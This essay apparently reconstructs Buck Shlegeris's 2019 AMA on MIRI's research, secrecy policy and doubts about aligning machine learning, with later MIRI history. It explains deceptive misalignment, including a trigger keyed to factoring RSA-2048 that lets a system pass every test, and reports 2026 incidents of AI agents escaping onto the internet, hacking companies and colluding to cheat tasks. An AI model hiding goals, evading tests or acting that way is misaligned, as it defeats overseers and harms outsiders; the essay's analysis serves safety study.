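# Buck Shlegeris's 2019 question-and-answer session on MIRI's research and strategy

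## The 2019 thread and what MIRI was doing at the time

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held an "ask me anything" (AMA) session on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an AMA, the host posts a short introduction, readers leave questions as comments, and the host picks which to answer. MIRI is a small and rather secretive nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risk from advanced AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think AI may be among the most important things to work on, so the forum was a natural place for a MIRI researcher to take questions.

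The thread uses some terms without defining them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples or rewards. This produces a huge collection of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading it, so alignment may be harder than it would be if designers wrote out the system's behaviour line by line.

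Shlegeris announced the session on Friday 15 November and did most of the answering on Tuesday 19 November. In the EA Forum's archived listing, the post has 123 points (the forum's tally of readers' votes) and 228 comments. Four other posts from the preceding eleven days have more points, but none has more than 56 comments. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) put Shlegeris's contribution at over 12,000 words, on subjects including advice for software engineers, what plans for alignment tend to look like, and decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational).

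Much of the thread is other people talking to each other. One reader asked what someone who did not feel clever or committed enough could do for the movement, and Shlegeris suggested helping to make local groups good. Other commenters then wrote far more about the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and one of its staff joined in to defend and qualify its advice. A question about why academic philosophers were unenthusiastic about MIRI's decision theory led to an even longer argument.

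Shlegeris opened *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* by saying that the answers would be personal views, not MIRI's, and that nobody else at MIRI would generally see them before they were posted. Shlegeris told readers to expect answers that were "relatively candid and informal" rather than polished.

The disclaimer matters more than usual because MIRI had no single house opinion. *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser*, its December appeal to donors (MIRI, 2019), described a flat organisation that wanted its researchers to build their own models of the alignment problem, and cited Shlegeris on the point. The same appeal shows how much those models could change. Abram Demski, one of the institute's better-known researchers, had spent the year moving from the traditional decision-theoretic approach, which treats learning and deciding as separate problems, towards theories of learning.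 An answer in the thread is therefore good evidence of what one well-informed insider thought in 2019, but weaker evidence of what MIRI thought, especially where Shlegeris was explaining the motives behind other people's research.

### Half research, half recruitment

According to the opening post, Shlegeris spent about half the job on technical work and half on recruitment and outreach. The technical work consisted of thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. Most of it fell under MIRI's policy of keeping results internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, so there were many questions Shlegeris could not answer. Readers could still ask anything, and Shlegeris would decide which questions to leave unanswered.

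In the recruitment half of his job, Shlegeris did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs and handled admissions for a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, where he also taught classes and led discussions. MIRI ran these workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. They were free to attend, lasted four and a half days each, and combined discussion of AI risk with training in how to think about hard questions. MIRI held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. The workshops were its main source of new staff and people on job trials.

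Shlegeris also managed the AI Safety Retraining Program, which paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into safety work. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, recommended $150,000 for it. The list also includes a five-day road trip along the US East Coast, on which Shlegeris led a group of effective altruists to meetups for readers of the blog *Slate Star Codex* and to local effective altruism groups.

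This recruiting was part of a fast expansion. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due to join in February, would bring the research team to 20. It was spending about $6 million a year.

### What MIRI was researching

The growth followed from a change in the research. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the change in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), a long post that several staff members wrote together and he endorsed. Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its work was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. It now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, so someone who could find and interview engineers became much more useful.

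The older line of work went back to a 2014 agenda called agent foundations. By 2018 its central topic was embedded agency, the theory of a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program is outside the board, can represent the board completely, and never has to predict its own conclusions. But an AI acting in the real world has no clean boundary between itself and its surroundings. It is too small to hold a full model of the world, it has to reason about itself, and its own parts may work against each other. MIRI wanted a mathematical account of how such an AI could reason well, and this was still a major focus in 2018.

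MIRI was also pursuing newer research directions that grew out of ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The most ambitious was a search for a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all modern machine learning. Gradient descent starts with a network of adjustable numbers and a measure of the network's error. It calculates which way a small change to each number would reduce the error, adjusts all the numbers accordingly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody needs to understand how the resulting network works. MIRI hoped to find a foundation for optimization (the search for whatever scores best on some measure) that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, but that people could understand and direct from the start. The new foundation did not need to be as fast or convenient as machine learning.

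Soares briefly described two further themes. MIRI wanted to find parts of thinking that could be transparent *as* thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. It also wanted to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any researchers had yet managed to put into a computer. He contrasted all of this with work on making existing systems more robust. MIRI expected that even large gains in robustness would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

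In practice a lot of the work was programming in Haskell. A Haskell program is built out of mathematical functions, and before it runs, the compiler checks that their types match, so that a function expecting a list of numbers, for example, never receives text. Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks. In its stronger forms, a type can express a theorem, and a program of that type amounts to a proof of it. This gave the engineers a definite goal, since code either passed the type checker or did not.

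The update contains no algorithms, results or experiments from the new directions, because MIRI was withholding the technical details. Outsiders therefore had to judge the programme by its aims and by the record of the people running it. Soares acknowledged that the new optimization methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that most people outside MIRI would probably consider the work academic and of no practical interest.

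### Deconfusion

MIRI called the goal of its research "deconfusion". Soares defined this as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and used infinity as an example. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. By twenty, Soares no longer was, though he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because people such as Georg Cantor had since developed better concepts that anyone could learn.

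Cantor's approach counts two collections as the same size if their members can pair off with none left over. Suppose eight new objects are put in front of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each old number *n* moves to place *n* + 8, the new objects fill the first eight places, and everything still pairs off with the whole numbers. So 8 plus infinity is infinity, with no paradox. The child went wrong in the subtraction. Removing every whole number above 8 leaves eight numbers, while removing only the even numbers leaves infinitely many. Both removals take away infinite collections of the same size, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, and it doesn't follow that 8 equals 0. Following this takes no more cleverness than a mathematician of 1700 had, only concepts that were developed later.

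MIRI believed that the basic ideas of alignment were still in their 1700 state. Soares gave the example of "reasoning about the real world", since some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system does this. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, reasons about a board and poses no risk of taking over anything, however much computing power it gets. The difference between AlphaGo and a dangerous system is hard to state. Perhaps the dangerous system contains a model of reality, but Soares could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits presumably counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. On this view, engineers who meant to aim a very powerful system at a chosen target would need sharper notions of "aim" and "optimize" than anyone yet had.

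MIRI's best example of success was logical induction, its method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. No machine learning engineer used it, and Soares did not expect them to. He was excited because MIRI could now write down a theory of how to do this in principle, which it could not have done a few years earlier.

Progress on deconfusion is harder to check than a proof, though, because people can feel that they understand something better when they are mistaken. The update's historical comparisons (Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity, which James Clerk Maxwell condensed into a few equations) are to intuitions that turned out well, so they don't show how often groups with equally strong intuitions get nowhere. MIRI conceded in the update that the case for its progress rested, for the time being, mostly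 on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

A year later, little more information was public. In MIRI's 2019 appeal, published within weeks of the AMA, Soares reported slower progress than expected and disappointment at how much time had gone into clearing up confusions before any exciting results arrived. He also said he felt less confused every week. As an example, he described discovering that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Such insights are what one would hope for from a programme of this kind, but outside readers had no way to judge their value.

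### A field without agreed experts

In the opening post of the AMA, Shlegeris described a difficulty that applied to MIRI as much as to anyone. He wrote that AI safety was growing in an awkward way, with many people joining who had quite different ideas of what the problem was and how to attack it. He asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" (his quotation marks) will think their research direction is misguided.

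In 2019 alignment researchers were disagreeing about machines that did not exist, so they could not settle their disputes by experiment, as rival schools in young sciences often can, and a newcomer could not wait for the results. Soares, writing for MIRI, had already acknowledged that most people in the field looked at its researchers "kind of funny" when they got excited about things like logical induction, and that anyone unmoved by the older work would probably be unmoved by the new. The disagreement also had a practical effect on Shlegeris's work. Half of his job was to help talented programmers decide whether to change careers, and many of the people they might ask for a second opinion would tell them that MIRI was on the wrong track.

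### How the thread spread

Rob Bensinger copied the opening post to LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers, within an hour of the announcement (Bensinger 2019, *EA Forum AMA*). The copy received 30 points and no comments, so the conversation stayed on the Effective Altruism Forum. MIRI mentioned the AMA in its 25 November newsletter and listed it among its recent public writing in the December fundraiser.

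The most substantial notice came on 27 November in issue 75 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research edited by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI. Shah picked out six of Shlegeris's beliefs and gave a verdict on each. Shah strongly agreed that people working on alignment had radically different pictures of the problem, and that the ideas in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own, were extremely important. The agreement was weaker on three other points:

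- Shlegeris would probably not work on AI safety if the chance of AGI within 50 years were below 30 percent.
- Experienced safety researchers think of a solution as many parts that handle different subproblems, and do not look for a single story that covers everything.
- Criticism from outside matters relatively little in a field that has not yet worked out which kinds of argument are important.

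Shah rejected only one of the six, the claim that AI built by "business-as-usual" machine learning will end up with goals other than the ones its makers trained it on, that this won't be easy to fix, and that the only solution is a much clearer understanding of what one is building. This is nearly the whole case for MIRI's research programme. Shah added a caution that relates to Shlegeris's opening condition: Shlegeris made the claim in reply to a question about MIRI's motives, so he might have been describing what MIRI believed rather than his own view.

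## Why Shlegeris doubted that ordinary machine learning could be made safe

The claim that Shah rejected comes from one short paragraph of the AMA. A reader had asked about the general motivation behind MIRI's research. Shlegeris answered, "speaking very much for myself and not for MIRI", with three premises and a conclusion:

- Developers who carry on with business-as-usual machine learning will probably end up using some kind of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks until it has learned how to learn new ones. The resulting systems will be "completely uninterpretable", and nobody will be able to fix their inner alignment (roughly, whether a system has adopted the goal its designers trained it on).
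- By default, these systems won't cope with the strain of radically improving themselves. Their goals will shift by accident along the way.
- Transparency tools, adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the system fail) and work on robustness can't fix this.
- The only hope of aligning really powerful AI is therefore a much clearer picture of what people are doing when they build it.

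To illustrate the premise about self-improvement, Shlegeris imagined trying to make a physicist by giving a ten-year-old mind-altering drugs and the ability to do brain surgery on themselves. The child plans each new operation with a brain changed by the last one. If an operation slightly alters what the child cares about, those altered values guide the next operation, and nothing restores the original ones.

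MIRI helped develop a well-known reply to this worry, but it only covers changes whose effects the AI can predict. The reply is that an AI with good goals should want to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them. Soares counted this argument among the reasons to think that an aligned AI is at least possible in theory. Shlegeris, however, was worried about accidents, and a system produced by opaque training may understand its own workings no better than its designers do.

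### Inner and outer alignment

The premise about inner alignment relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues. They thanked Shlegeris, among many others, for comments on drafts.

Suppose engineers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every maze they train it on has a green lamp over the exit. A program that heads for the exit and one that heads for green lamps will earn the same rewards, so training could produce either one. If the engineers later put the lamp in a dead end, the lamp-seeking program will skillfully find its way to the dead end. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the program learned a different goal from the one the engineers rewarded. Outer alignment is about whether the engineers rewarded the right goal. If they wanted a program that finds its way through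 the maze but rewarded only arrival, a program could pursue the rewarded goal by smashing through the walls.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with learned programs that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which they called mesa-optimizers. Soares used human evolution as an example of how this can go wrong. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced brains that pursue things that only used to coincide with spreading genes. People now invent ice cream and birth control without feeling that they are making a mistake.

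The paper is more conditional than Shlegeris's summary of the problem. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative, and wrote that inner alignment is no concern if mesa-optimizers are very unlikely in advanced systems. If they are likely but preventable, it may be better to build systems without them than to try to give them the right goals. Shlegeris's argument holds only if mesa-optimizers are both likely and hard to avoid. He expected them because meta-learning systems might be much more powerful at tasks like solving maths problems, which would give developers a strong incentive to build such systems.

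The engineers in the example can catch the lamp-seeker by moving the lamp. Deceptive misalignment is harder to catch. A deceptively misaligned system has a goal of its own and understands that its designers are training it and will change it if it misbehaves. Its best way to protect its goal is to behave as they want until training ends. Good behaviour in tests is therefore not evidence of a good goal, because deceptive and aligned systems would both behave well.

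This helps to explain why Shlegeris found it much easier to imagine being persuaded that someone had solved outer alignment than inner alignment. He compared the difficulty of recognising a solution in general to that of being persuaded that an operating system is secure. A computer that nobody has broken into may still have security holes that nobody has found.

### An argument against the alternatives

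A commenter thanked Shlegeris for the answer but noted that he had argued only that the current approach will fail by default and that a different one is needed. The commenter said he had not made a positive case, which would describe such an approach and explain why it could work.

I think the objection is right. Even if every premise is true, it follows only that ordinary machine learning won't produce a safe AGI. MIRI's replacement could be "the only hope" and still have a very small chance of success. The argument also works by eliminating rival methods, so it can't rule out one that nobody had thought of in 2019.

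Other answers in the thread suggest that Shlegeris didn't have a strong positive case for MIRI's approach. He had joined MIRI "without a strong inside view model of why their work made sense". He joined mostly because Soares had impressed him on computer science and physics, because Yudkowsky seemed very smart from his writing, and because he could offer MIRI functional programming and help with recruiting. These may be decent reasons to take a job, but they give an outsider little help in judging the research. In the AMA he still described working on MIRI's approach as one of the two main gambles of his career.

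### A solution made of parts

Elsewhere in the thread, while listing things about AI safety that he thought too few people knew, Shlegeris gave a rather different picture. Here he treated deceptive misalignment as a problem that a combination of four components might solve:

- Restrictions on which machine learning techniques the developers use.
- Regularization towards transparency. Regularization means adding a penalty during training, so that the system scores well only if it also has some further property. In this case the property is being easy to understand.
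- Interpretability techniques, which are methods for working out what a trained network is doing by examining its insides.
- An adversarial setup, in which the developers use the system itself to answer whether any questions exist that would make it behave unacceptably.

Each component can be stronger or weaker, and strength in one makes up for weakness in another. If the penalty for opacity works well, the interpretability tools can be less powerful, because the network is easier to interpret. If the adversarial setup is very reliable, developers can choose from more training techniques. Stronger versions also have a drawback, since by "stronger" Shlegeris meant more restrictive as well as having nicer properties.

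He said that none of these ideas were original to him, and that he himself used to look for a single overall story instead.

The components aren't fully interchangeable, though. Shlegeris thought an adversarial setup could become strong enough to catch systems that had the wrong goal but weren't hiding it. He didn't think it could deal with deceptive systems unless the interpretability tools were good enough to get around "things like the RSA 2048 problem".

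### The RSA-2048 problem

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Its makers published it as a challenge, without the primes. A computer can multiply two primes of that size in almost no time, but in 2019 nobody knew a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Much of the world's encryption depended on this kind of difficulty.

If we call the number *N*, we can imagine a system that does something terrible when its input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is *N*, and otherwise behaves perfectly. The system can quickly check any input for such a pair, but its testers can't write an input that would trigger the terrible behavior, because they would have to factor *N*. The system would therefore pass all their tests, even if they ran billions.

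Asking the system for help doesn't solve this problem. It can't factor *N* either, so it couldn't produce the dangerous input even if it tried. It might know the rule exists and be able to report it, but a deceptive system would have a reason not to.

A system has no special reason to care about prime numbers. The rule stands in for any sign of the end of training that testers cannot fake, such as a discovery made after the training period or a long and consistent record of real events. A system that waits for such a sign can behave flawlessly in every test and still be dangerous in the world.

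In principle, looking inside the system could solve this problem. Someone who could read the network might find the part that multiplies two numbers, compares the result with *N* and switches to a different behaviour, and they could recognise the danger without knowing the primes. But the mechanism could be spread across a huge number of connections and have no recognisable form, which is why Shlegeris thought the whole plan depended on how powerful the interpretability tools were.

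### How the two answers fit together

The two answers seem to conflict. Shlegeris wrote that transparency and adversarial training can't fix the problem when he explained the motivation for MIRI's research, but he wrote that "some combination of adversarial training and transparency techniques" could solve it when he described the four components.

Shah raised one possible explanation, that the bleaker answer may have been MIRI's view and not Shlegeris's own. But Shlegeris began his reply by saying that he was speaking for himself, and he introduced the four components as "some of my beliefs".

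I think it's more likely that the answers are about different things. The pessimistic one is a forecast about business-as-usual machine learning. The four components include restrictions on training and a penalty for opacity, which would already depart from business as usual, and Shlegeris didn't say that anyone was close to having strong enough tools. He could consistently believe that the four components would solve the problem and that nobody will build them in time.

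The components are also aimed at deception. They don't obviously help with goals that drift while a system improves itself, so a developer could have all four and still face the problem of the ten-year-old surgeon. This only partly resolves the conflict, because Shlegeris said flatly that "we can't fix this", while his more hopeful answer shows that he had thought of exceptions. Readers who took the bleak paragraph as his whole view would have misunderstood him.

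### Christiano's more hopeful view

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, was the main critic of MIRI's pessimism who had engaged with it in detail. In an August 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failures of alignment would make the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, a figure he called "kind of a random number". He put the odds that there is a non-trivial problem at about two to one, and thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve it on paper in advance. He supposed that MIRI's figure for the chance of such a solution was above zero but low.

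Part of his optimism came from experience with algorithms. He thought that clean problems that aren't provably impossible can often be solved with a year of effort, and many of the rest with ten or a hundred. (One of his exceptions was factoring, which the RSA-2048 example depends on.) So he inferred little from a few people having briefly tried alignment and found it hard. He also thought that humanity had several separate chances to avoid catastrophe. The problem might be easy, people might cope with it as it came up, or they might decline to build something that looked likely to destroy everything they valued.

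Christiano also disagreed with MIRI about self-improvement. MIRI often used evolution as a warning, but Christiano pictured a breeder trying to produce an animal that was slightly smarter than humans and also friendly and docile, and he thought this might well work. MIRI replied that the animal wouldn't stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence. Christiano didn't see why it would have to. He thought the first generation only needed to be a little smarter than its makers and willing to help them with the next, and that each generation would add smarter minds to the work of keeping the process safe.

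Christiano said he hadn't thought that much about inner alignment, but he considered adversarial training close to working for it. He accepted that it can miss cases where a system checks for something easy to recognise but hard to construct, which is the RSA-2048 problem, though he didn't call it that. He suggested two ways to address this. Researchers could use interpretability to show that the system depends on a fact it shouldn't. Or the attacker, instead of having to produce a real input, could show how the system might conceivably misbehave, for example by describing what it would do if its check came out positive.

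By his account, people at MIRI replied that this didn't address the essence of the problem. Christiano asked where their idea of the essence came from, since there had been hardly any proposed solutions whose failure could have revealed it.

A reader of the AMA asked Shlegeris why the two sides were so far apart on whether the problem could be solved on paper. He replied that Christiano was probably right about the causes of the disagreement, and that the interview matched his own impression of Christiano's beliefs. His reply did not address which side was right. In another answer, Shlegeris said that if he weren't doing his current job, he might write up the case against the approaches of Christiano and Chris Olah, who is known for work on interpretability. He thought both deserved better rebuttals from a MIRI-style perspective than they had received. Yudkowsky had published some objections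 to Christiano, but much of the case for Shlegeris's third premise had evidently not been written down.

### What became of MIRI's alternative

In December 2020, thirteen months after the AMA, MIRI (2020) announced that its leaders had lost confidence in the research directions they began in 2017 to find this clearer picture. Soares wrote that the search for new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

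Soares didn't know whether the research had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Only a fault in the theory would show that the idea was wrong. He also said MIRI was stopping because progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. The failure hadn't made him or his colleagues any more hopeful about other people's proposals, so MIRI still shared Shlegeris's doubts about ordinary machine learning but had lost its best candidate for an alternative.

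MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. After several years of trying other options, it made policy and public communication its top priority in its MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update. In a newsletter that April, MIRI (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

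The argument stayed much the same after the change. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Shlegeris wrote something close to this in 2019, but the recommended response is now to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. MIRI's appeal to donors that December (MIRI 2025) described a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the race. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

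MIRI was still on this course in 2026. According to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), its writers had begun publishing news and commentary on AI seven days a week, and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. MIRI had also published an article in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a global halt. It was now looking for writers and people with policy experience, whereas in 2019 it had wanted to hire Haskell programmers.

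### The argument in the light of 2026

Christiano said in 2019 that he could change his mind based on evidence about whether AI systems would start to behave well merely to win people's trust, despite modest efforts to prevent it, and how well they responded to simple oversight.

The events of 2026 are bad news for AI oversight. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. The three are campaigners defending a book, but the basic facts don't depend on their account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models during tests of hacking ability. The companies were reportedly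 working on more powerful models at the same time.

So ordinary training, even with all the safety work that two leading companies added, did not reliably produce systems that stay within their instructions. This counts against the hope that problems will be easy to fix as they come up. It is weaker evidence for Shlegeris's particular diagnosis, because failures with different causes can look the same from the outside. An agent that cheats on a test may have a hidden goal of its own, or it may have learned that high scores earn rewards. In the second case, the designers rewarded the wrong thing, and the failure is one of outer alignment.

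The premise that the systems would be "completely uninterpretable" is harder to judge from such incidents. Taken literally, it is false if researchers can explain any part of what a network does. But a weaker premise would be enough for the argument: that networks are too opaque for anyone to rule out a hidden trigger. A tool that explains many ordinary features of a network might still miss that trigger.

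Some indirect evidence suggests that the weaker version still holds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as an irresponsible race towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's alignment lead echoed the concern and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning systems that powerful, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). If interpretability tools could already certify that a system had no hidden goals, the company would have at least a large part of a solution. The admission is what one would expect if Shlegeris's more hopeful answer was right and the components are still too weak. It doesn't show that such tools are impossible, which is what his bleaker answer implied.

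## Keeping research private and doing without outside experts

MIRI kept most of its work on an alternative to ordinary machine learning private, so outsiders could not check whether the work was making progress. Nate Soares explained in the 2018 update that under this policy, called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares knew that this would disappoint people who expect a research nonprofit to publish its ideas. He said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, and wasn't offering an argument that would convince every rational person to adopt the same strategy.

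### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI kept its research private partly because it thought it was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to strangers takes time. Soares doubted that the strangers gained much from it, since he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them. He also expected privacy to help researchers concentrate, as many startup founders say it does for them.

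MIRI was also afraid that a better theory of how to align an AI might help people build a more powerful one, speeding up the technology it was worried about. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why it was hard to predict whether this would happen. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound in place of a single rounded number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 comes out as something between 2 and 3. The user can then see how large the error could be, but no calculation gets faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and it could always publish later.

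This danger is smaller if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how anyone builds it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

The least obvious reason for the policy was that fear of publication can inhibit thinking. According to Soares, many MIRI researchers flinched away from having ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas might be dangerous. The policy let them have an idea first, discuss it with colleagues, and decide about publication later. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would leave, and researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. This is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from people who already liked the approach and concerns how the work felt, not whether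 it produced better results.

The problem seems real, though. When Bensinger (2018) shared the update on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim replied that people in biosecurity have a similar problem. They avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some threats, in case they give bad actors ideas, and Manheim thought that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside.

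### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI expected keeping its research private to have substantial drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out new researchers and would get less feedback from visitors and scholars elsewhere. Outside researchers would lose the benefit of its ideas. Donors would have less information to judge it by, and secrecy would create social friction and administrative work. Soares promised to work hard on the recruitment problem and wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected the other drawbacks to affect MIRI more or less in full.

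In comments on LessWrong, Ben Pace thought the policy of keeping research private was very bad for building up a field of alignment research, but sensible for a group that cared only about making progress itself. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who eventually solve the problem may still be students, who learn whether they are suited to the work by reading what MIRI publishes. Another reader, who was planning a dissertation on related questions, didn't want to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew.

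John Maxwell gave an example that partly supports isolation. He said that at NASA, three teams separately write software to the same specification, and the final system follows the majority when the three programs disagree. Teams that work apart are less likely to share a mistake. But NASA catches mistakes by comparing the teams' results, and nobody can do that for a research group that works alone and doesn't show anyone its results.

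The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, joined MIRI around the time of the AMA, and they agreed that his research would stay public by default. He thought safety researchers needed to collaborate with the wider machine learning community. He would still check his work for possible harms before releasing it. His agenda was separate from MIRI's private research directions, so publishing his work didn't help anyone judge those.

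The effect on funding is unclear. Shlegeris said he was somewhat surprised that more people hadn't stopped donating. He passed on Bensinger's explanation that MIRI had announced the policy in April 2017 and suspected that fundraising would get harder, but received significantly more money that year and strong support afterwards. Bensinger didn't claim that the policy had caused this. Cryptocurrency prices had soared in 2017, and MIRI had recently hired someone who worked on fundraising.

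The 2017 figures are also weak evidence because some of the money that arrived after the policy began was a reward for published research. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, largely because MIRI's published work on logical induction had impressed one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

### Shlegeris's case for doing without critics

A reader asked Shlegeris how much he worried that MIRI's research would suffer from a lack of outside criticism. He worried very little about losing critics who wouldn't have engaged deeply with the work even if they could see it. He also thought MIRI rarely changed its strategy after talking to people who did engage deeply but saw the world very differently, such as Christiano. He reasoned that if public debate wasn't going to change MIRI's mind, making that debate harder would do little harm.

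Shlegeris also argued more generally that researchers in a young field have less shared experience to draw on when they criticize each other's work. Physicists have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument tend to be wrong, but alignment researchers had not. He therefore thought it plausible that people with different intuitions should work separately for a while and hope that some of them would eventually make progress that persuaded the rest.

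Shlegeris wrote that by engaging less with critics, MIRI was probably raising the chance that "we're barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the gamble was worth taking. He was more concerned about losing help from outsiders who understood the work, such as Christiano, who had made significant contributions to MIRI's research and whose ideas were now less accessible to MIRI. Elsewhere in the thread, he described a conversation with a safety researcher from another organisation in which neither could share some of what they had learned at work. One of them compared their situation to that of two people on ice who have pushed off from each other and can no longer change course.

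### Was the criticism useless, or was MIRI not listening?

MIRI's strategy didn't change, perhaps because its critics had nothing useful to say about it, or perhaps because they did and MIRI failed to respond. Shlegeris considered something like the second possibility, writing that outsiders might not shift MIRI's strategy because "we're totally confused about how to think about all of this". But he didn't expect MIRI to resolve the confusion soon, so he thought it should go ahead wholeheartedly.

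This doesn't really follow. If MIRI was too confused to tell good criticism from bad, it was probably also too confused to be sure of its own research direction. The direction might still be worth pursuing, but that uncertainty is a reason to want more outside checks.

His own answer also suggests that the critics had useful things to say. He said that individual researchers at MIRI, including himself, often changed their minds after talking to people like Christiano, and that he had even changed his after talking to people who weren't very engaged. These changes may have been about technical details that didn't affect strategy, but the researchers were clearly learning something from the conversations.

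Another commenter estimated that Christiano and MIRI's leaders had spent more than 25 hours, and maybe more than 100, arguing about their research agendas. The commenter thought each side could explain many of the other's views well enough to pass for a supporter. If so, more of the same conversation probably wouldn't have helped much.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2020 because its private research had made disappointing progress. This suggests that MIRI could respond to evidence, but that its own results influenced it more than other people's arguments did. Outside critics never saw the work, so nobody can say whether they would have spotted the problems sooner.

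MIRI's leaders later argued with their critics in public at much greater length. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Yudkowsky and Soares held a series of discussions with Christiano, Shah and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. In one transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed, but Yudkowsky kept track of evidence on both sides. He shared one item as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he brought up EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games, and said the result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

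### How to recognise a crank

Shlegeris had to judge another group's research as an outsider when a reader asked about the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small group working on a mathematical theory of conscious experience. QRI's best-known idea is the symmetry theory of valence. It assumes that some mathematical object has exactly the same structure as an experience, and holds that the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant the experience is.

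Shlegeris considered QRI's work "crank philosophy", though he said its members were nice people and knew far more neuroscience than he did. He expected pleasantness to depend on many complicated, interconnected mechanisms in the brain. Even if symmetry mattered in humans, he would be extremely surprised if nobody could build a conscious, goal-directed machine without it. He was also put off by the confidence of Michael Johnson, QRI's executive director, who had given the theory an 80 percent chance of being true. Shlegeris was willing to bet $10,000 at even odds that the theory would not "usher in a new science and era of emotional well-being".

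Johnson admitted that the 80 percent was a bit glib and broke it into parts. He gave at least an 80 percent chance that experiences have an exact mathematical description, and a 95 percent chance that, if so, the symmetry theory is true. The chance that both are true is then 76 percent. He also gave a 70 percent chance that QRI's method of analysing brain activity is a good way to measure the symmetry. If that figure assumes the first two claims, the chance that all three are true is about 53 percent.

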